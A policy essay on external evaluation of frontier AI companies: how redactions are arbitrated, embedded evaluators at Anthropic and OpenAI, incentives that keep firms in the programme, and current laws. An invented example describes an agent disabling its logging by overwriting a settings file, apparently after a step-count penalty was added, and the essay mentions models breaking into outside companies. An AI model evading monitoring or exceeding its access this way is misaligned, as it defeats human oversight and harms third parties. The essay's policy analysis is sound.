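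If Tarnwick and the evaluator disagree about a cut, the arbiter decides. US judges do similar work when a party to a lawsuit asks to keep a document secret. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright case against Anthropic, rules on such requests one by one and denies by default any it does not approve. An arbiter should adopt the same default, so that the company has to justify secrecy. The judge also sealed, "for now", a list of the works covered by a settlement. Much or all of the information was already public, but having it in one place made the risk of misleading mass messages too great before the court had approved the settlement. Safety reports raise the same problem, since several harmless facts about a safeguard may add up to instructions for defeating it. An arbiter could likewise keep such facts secret only until a particular event makes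 secrecy unnecessary.

Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR, which McCandlish says is separate from the November assessment, includes part of this procedure. It limits redactions to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is a large improvement on letting the company remove anything non-public, but METR can only object to a redaction, whereas an arbiter could overrule it. The exception for privileged information is also a risk, because a company that has its lawyers run an internal investigation may be able to claim privilege over the results.

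On publication day, the administrator gives the unredacted report to a public authority. This should happen with every report, even the unremarkable ones, so that a deposit is never itself a sign of trouble. A government AI institute could then state publicly whether the redactions match their codes and whether the redacted evidence reasonably supports the conclusion. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full METR report. That might work for one famous report, but routine deposits would be better because each subpoena needs new political support and arrives late.

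This would give readers a second opinion. In the earlier calculation, agreement from an authority as reliable as the evaluator and completely independent of it would raise the reader's estimate from 63 to 87 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because both would be reading the same documents and could make the same mistake. Companies will worry about leaks and freedom-of-information requests. A reading room from which officials cannot take copies would reduce the risk of leaks, and a legal exemption for business secrets would reduce the risk from information requests. If no suitable authority will accept the reports, the administrator should hold them until one does.

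### The procedure applied to one passage

Suppose the draft report on Tarnwick, due out on 15 May, contains this invented passage:

> In 4 of 50 long jobs, the agent switched off logging by overwriting a settings file that the logging service rereads every ninety seconds. The behaviour appeared after Tarnwick began deducting 0.3 points from an agent's reward for each extra step. An engineer had reported it in November, and a manager closed the report without an investigation.

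Tarnwick asks to remove the method in the first sentence as hazardous, and the other two sentences as trade secrets. It doesn't ask to remove the failure rate, because the agreement protects that figure.

The evaluator agrees to the first cut because an intruder, or another agent that had read the report, could use the same method to hide on Tarnwick's servers. The second cut goes to the arbiter. The size of the deduction might help a competitor, but other developers need to know that rewarding speed may have encouraged agents to disable their logs. The arbiter removes the figure and the formula and has the evaluator describe the change in general terms. The arbiter refuses the third cut because a competitor could not use the knowledge that Tarnwick ignored a warning to build anything. But colleagues could easily identify the manager, so the evaluator writes "Tarnwick" instead of mentioning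 the manager.

The public version reads:

> The agent switched off logging in 4 of 50 long jobs (H1). The behaviour appeared after Tarnwick began to reward agents for finishing in fewer steps (T1). An engineer had reported it in November, and Tarnwick closed the report without investigating.

A log at the back explains the codes.

| Request | Size and subject | Importance, according to the evaluator | Decision | Release |
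|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 14 words on how the agent switched off logging | The conclusion stands without them | Agreed | After the repair, or on 13 August at the latest |
| T1 | 18 words on how Tarnwick rewards agents | They support the explanation of the cause; the failure rate does not depend on them | 11 words removed and summarised | 15 November |
| T2 | 16 words on an earlier warning by staff | The conclusion that Tarnwick handles warnings badly depends on them | Refused | Published |

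The log includes the refused request, so readers can see that Tarnwick made it. This should discourage Tarnwick from labelling an embarrassing sentence a trade secret, but it may also deter an honest company from making a doubtful but reasonable request. To limit that effect, the administrator can publish the number of refused requests for every company in the round, so that one or two refusals look normal. The findings ledger would record the whole finding as published with redactions.

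### Hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

The arbiter could test for a hazard by asking what a malicious reader could do with the text. Usually only the method is dangerous, as it was with Tarnwick's logs.

The arbiter can check whether a company is only trying to avoid embarrassment by asking if it would still want the redaction had the finding been the opposite. Tarnwick would gladly have published "No engineer had reported the behaviour", so the subject is not a secret and Tarnwick objects only to the finding. A real trade secret passes this test. For example, Tarnwick would want to hide the size of its deduction whether the figure was 0.3 or 0.5.

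Redaction is most difficult when a fact matters both to competitors and to the public's understanding of a risk. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that such facts lead to disputes and redactions, according to CNA. The November evidence seems to be an example, and McCandlish defended its removal on both commercial and safety grounds. His safety argument is plausible, but it could justify removing almost anything that explains why a company is moving quickly. Anthropic also profits from the secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a given cut.

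An arbiter could tell the two reasons apart by asking whether the company would show the passage to a public authority that builds no models. A company worried only about helping other developers should agree, once it is satisfied with the authority's security. If it still refuses, the arbiter has grounds to suspect another concern.

The arbiter could also ask for less precise figures. "Training efficiency tripled in a year" is evidence of acceleration, and it doesn't reveal how to achieve the same gain. But competitors could benefit from knowing that the gain is possible, so "between two and five times" would be safer. METR's data included figures on training efficiency, headcount and compute, some of which might have been publishable as ranges. Only someone who has read the full report can judge whether that would have worked.

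If the arbiter still cannot decide, the choice should depend on which mistake is easier to undo. Nobody can take back a published method for defeating a safeguard, so a possible hazard should stay hidden for a short, fixed time while an expert examines it. For a possible trade secret, the decision should depend on the evaluator's statement of importance. If the conclusion stands without the passage, readers lose little and the arbiter can let the company withhold it. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish at least a general version. A passage that is probably just embarrassing should appear in full.

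An arbiter might approve forty cuts that are each reasonable but together leave a main conclusion with no public evidence behind it. So once the arbiter has finished, the evaluator should reread the public version as an outsider would and mark whether readers can check each main conclusion, can partly check it, or must take it on trust. These marks should go on the front page, next to the conclusions, because journalists and officials will often quote a conclusion without opening the log at the back.

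## Keeping companies in the programme

Tarnwick's new contract stops it from blocking a conclusion it has read, but covers only the rounds that Tarnwick joins. If its engineers suspect that the agent has found another way to hide its actions, Tarnwick can suppress the conclusion it expects by declining the next invitation.

### Who leaves when leaving is cheap

Suppose a published severe finding would cost any company 10, in lost sales and tougher regulation, and leaving the programme would cost it 3, in embarrassment. A company that puts its own chance of a severe finding at h expects to lose 10h by staying, so it leaves if

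10h > 3

Before the next round, five companies estimate their own chances of a severe finding: Marrick 10 per cent, Oskell 20, Pellow 50, Dunmere 60 and Tarnwick 70. If all five took part, the expected number of severe findings would be 2.1, the sum of these chances.

| Cost of leaving | Who stays | Severe findings readers can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Marrick, Oskell | 0.3 |
| 5.5 | Marrick, Oskell, Pellow | 0.8 |
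| 6.5 | Everyone except Tarnwick | 1.4 |
| 7.5 | All five | 2.1 |

If a company loses 3 by leaving, three of the five companies leave, and the programme loses six-sevenths of the severe findings. Raising that loss to 4.5 would not keep any of the three, because Pellow, the easiest to keep, expects to lose 5 by staying. These sums leave out what a company gains from a clean report, which would keep some undecided companies in. They also depend on each company judging its own risk correctly.

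Public pledges, joint agreements, pressure from customers or insurers, and laws can all discourage companies from leaving the programme. They differ in how strongly they do this and in who has to act when a company leaves anyway.

### Pledges, and the embedded evaluators

A pledge is quick and cheap to make. A company that breaks one loses face, provided outsiders can tell that it has done so.

The most important recent pledges are to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this pledge in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

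Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case. METR's six embedded staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier, which METR has, adds access similar to an employee's.

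SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can still veto the outside review of one of the report's most dangerous subjects. The middle tier's terms would also let Anthropic remove biological detail that is too hazardous to print. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

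Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, another of its evaluators, does not meet that standard well. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two firms also announced a partnership in December 2025 and have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

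OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards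 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Staff may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, an engineer who has heard both accounts may decide it is safer to say nothing.

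Apollo's freedom to publish is a clear improvement on the 2025 clause, which required OpenAI's written approval for publications. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new terms in a blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

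Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Tarnwick's evaluator that managers had known about the logging failure since November. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would need Tarnwick's attestation or a confirming record to publish this. If Tarnwick refused to attest and no record survived, readers would learn only about the refusal and how it limited the evaluator's conclusions.

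The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

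OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, does not mention Altman's pledge. That pledge contained no numbers or dates, so OpenAI could replace it with something weaker without clearly breaking its word at any point. Tarnwick should instead promise to join both rounds every year until the end of 2029, under the standard contract, and to have its chief executive publicly explain any absence. Anyone with the round register could check whether it had kept that promise.

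### Agreements that last several years

A joint agreement can go further, because it can change what a company knows when it decides to leave. Suppose all five companies sign a contract under which a departure takes effect only after the next three rounds, or about eighteen months. Tarnwick may know that this spring's agent has a problem, but it can't know much about an agent it hasn't built yet. If every company therefore estimated its risk in a later round as the average of the five, 42 per cent, it would expect to lose 4.2 in that round. A loss of 4.5 from leaving, which had no effect before, would now keep all five in the programme. In reality, a company with bad safety practices would still expect worse results than its rivals, so the effect would be smaller.

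The agreement could come into force once four companies had signed, so that no company had to go first. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could negotiate the agreement at those meetings. They would need to keep prices and release dates out of the discussion, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

A contract can't make leaving very expensive, though. A court might order Tarnwick to pay what it owes, but would be reluctant to make it open its servers to evaluators for another year. English and American courts may also refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is out of proportion to the other side's interest in the contract. The administrator could probably keep the fees paid in advance for the abandoned rounds, but a few million dollars is little to a frontier developer that wants to hide a severe finding.

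### Conditions set by customers and insurers

The threat of losing a large customer can matter more to a company. Suppose a group of banks buys AI services only from companies with a published report from the latest round. Tarnwick would have to weigh the harm from a bad report against losing all of those banks as customers, and the banks would not need to go to court to enforce their rule.

The threat works only if the banks can buy elsewhere. With five suppliers, they can probably do without one, but if three leave the programme together, the banks may drop the condition rather than give up the software. Customers also care mostly about the products they buy, while Tarnwick's logging failure happens on its own servers. And a bank might be content to read the report in confidence. The condition should therefore require a public report on the whole company.

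Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that has left the programme, or refuse to cover it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers find catastrophic AI risks hard to cover because they have no trusted outside assessment. Insurers would need several rounds of the programme's results before they could set prices, so insurance can't launch the programme. An insurer may also exclude the largest losses from its policies, which would leave it little reason to ask about them.

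Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that has spent two years promoting licensed independent verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recommends voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property, with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance as the incentives. For catastrophic risks, it says the stakes are too high to leave participation optional. This concession carries some weight because Fathom advocates market incentives and has little reason to understate what they can do.

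### What current laws and commitments require

Most of the official measures so far leave the choice of evaluator to the company. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed answer.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Who may publish | What follows refusal | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, for its own evaluations | What the Office demands, including source code | The Act gives the evaluator no right to publish | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
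| EU code of practice | The company | After release: the most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The evaluator, normally within 30 working days | A company may decline to sign, but must then show in another way that it complies with the Act | Since August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | What the law's access rules provide | The law sets publication rules for the results | Penalties, including for repeat violations | Every year from January 2028 |
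| California SB 813 | The company, if it volunteers | – | – | Nothing | From January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to | No required access | The company reports on itself | Nothing | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | The company | Controls, monitoring and detection | Reports go to a committee of the board | Bad publicity | Signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic and METR | The company | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Bad publicity | Since October 2026 |
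| OpenAI and Apollo | The company | Selected models and records, and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions | Bad publicity | Four months from November 2026 |

The EU has the strongest power to deal with companies that refuse evaluation. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. But it can use this power only when the company's own information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so the Act does not establish regular rounds of evaluation. The relevant duties also apply to models on the EU market, so a model that Tarnwick uses only on its own servers may fall outside them.

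The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have outside evaluators test a model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some evaluators free access and may not take legal action against them for publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory may delay publication by more than 30 working days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. These terms nearly ban company vetoes, but they protect only evaluators the company has accepted. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

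Illinois went further than other American states by passing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). According to LegiScan's summary, the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for the reporting, retention and publication of their results (*IL SB0315*, 2026).

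The law also requires large developers to send Illinois' emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). If Tarnwick's agent did serious damage while its logs were off, the state should hear about it without waiting for an audit.

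California chose a voluntary scheme. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI auditors. The final law puts a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Senator McNerney's office, which calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. Connecticut had authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Fathom was the source of the California bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

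Another California bill, AB 1405 (introduced in 2025), would register AI auditors and let people report misconduct by auditors. It is not in the table because it regulates auditors and would not require developers to hire one. The register could still help an administrator replace an evaluator.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither this law nor California's SB 53, which the amended version draws on, requires a third-party audit. SB 53 does require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments. Such a rule does little to deter companies from refusing outside evaluation, but it makes their refusal visible.

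The White House accord has more members than any evaluation so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, while the heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Signatories agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The evaluator reports to an independent committee of the company's board. None of the four commitments gives the public a right to see the reports, so Tarnwick could keep all four without publishing anything about its logs. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

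Congress has considered stronger measures. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which a federal centre would license verifiers to oversee frontier models. The verifiers would report violations and imminent threats to attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. By August, Freedman and Hadfield were supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal for licensed verifiers. The companies disagree about how far such a law should go. Fathom reports that Anthropic would let the government block a model that outsiders judge unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors.

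A law for this programme could require yearly participation, as Illinois does, and have someone other than the company appoint the evaluator, as the EU's AI Office can. It could also set a deadline after which the evaluator may publish, and cover internal models.

### A legal duty that regulators did not enforce

Such a law would achieve little without enforcement. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

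In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64 per cent), including 1,722 on time (41 per cent of all those due). The median time from the end of a trial to its report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

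The duty probably still improved reporting. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that sponsors reported on time for only 13 per cent of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012, before detailed rules came into force in 2017. The two studies selected trials differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that results were late or missing for about half. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress created the duty.

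Frontier developers might do better than these averages. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of compliance were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and similar bodies, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from poor administration, which a large AI company would have no excuse for. But a company that expects a severe finding has a stronger motive to miss a deadline than a university that misses one through oversight.

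A rarely enforced fine also changes the earlier calculation little. Suppose a company that leaves loses 3 through embarrassment, and the law adds a fine of 20. If the regulator collects the fine in one case in a hundred, a company that leaves loses 3.2 on average, and Pellow, Dunmere and Tarnwick still go. If the regulator collects it in three cases out of ten, the average loss is 9, and all five stay. Making a fine likely therefore does more to keep companies in the programme than making it large. The round register could make fines likely, because the regulator could see without investigating that Tarnwick's row was empty. The law could then have the fine start automatically on the day after the deadline and leave Tarnwick to argue for an exception.

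### Objections to compulsion

A company that has to publish what it finds may stop looking. Freedman and Hadfield write that Anthropic discovered its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure. If every discovery had brought an automatic fine, Anthropic would have had a reason not to review them. Disclosures can also be used against a company in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawyer at another company could easily conclude that it is safer to record fewer incidents.

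This objection is weak for the tests in a round, because the evaluators look for the problems and the register fixes the number of runs. It is much stronger for internal records, which only the company can create. The law can require companies to keep logs and treat a missing log as a finding. It can also punish a problem less if the company reports it first. Suppose the penalty for a failure is 10 if the evaluator discovers it and 4 if Tarnwick reports it. If the evaluator has a 50 per cent chance of discovering it, the average penalty for keeping quiet is 5, and Tarnwick does better to search and report. If the chance is only 30 per cent, the average penalty is 3, and Tarnwick does better not to look. The objection therefore holds wherever evaluators have poor access to internal records, and a lower penalty for reporting can't make up for that.

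Compulsory audits may also turn into routine paperwork. The Illinois law runs this risk because the developer hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there, and the auditor checks compliance. The result of that check depends on what the rules require. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that reviewing whether a company follows its own safety framework can improve compliance and reassure outsiders, though reviews cost money and carry some risk to security and reputation. But the company writes the framework, so if Tarnwick's doesn't cover logging on internal servers, Tarnwick can pass every year while its agent switches off the logs.

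Fathom replies that verifiers should examine the models themselves with their own tools, which would have caught Tarnwick if the evaluators had access to its internal jobs. Verifiers also need enough people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. From 2028 every large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor each year, and the field already struggles to hire. If the state accepts whoever is available, it will get only paperwork. The objection applies if companies must hire an auditor of their choice, but not if they must undergo fixed tests by an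 evaluator whom someone else appoints and a common fund pays.

Developers abroad may stay out of the programme. A law can cover foreign developers that sell in its jurisdiction, as the EU's does by applying to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Few developers would give up so large a market to avoid an evaluation. But no American or European law can give an evaluator access to the internal agents of a company that does all its work and business elsewhere. A company that only posts its model online for anyone to download would also be hard to fine if it had no assets in the country.

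This objection points to a real limit on what the programme can learn, but it is a poor reason to exempt companies that the law can reach. Those companies' agents can do damage whatever a foreign competitor does. The closed list of redactions already protects the trade secrets that domestic companies may fear revealing to rivals who disclose nothing. The administrator can still invite foreign developers and record their answers, and evaluators can test any publicly available model, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. The register should label those results as tests of a model only, so that nobody mistakes them for an assessment of the company.
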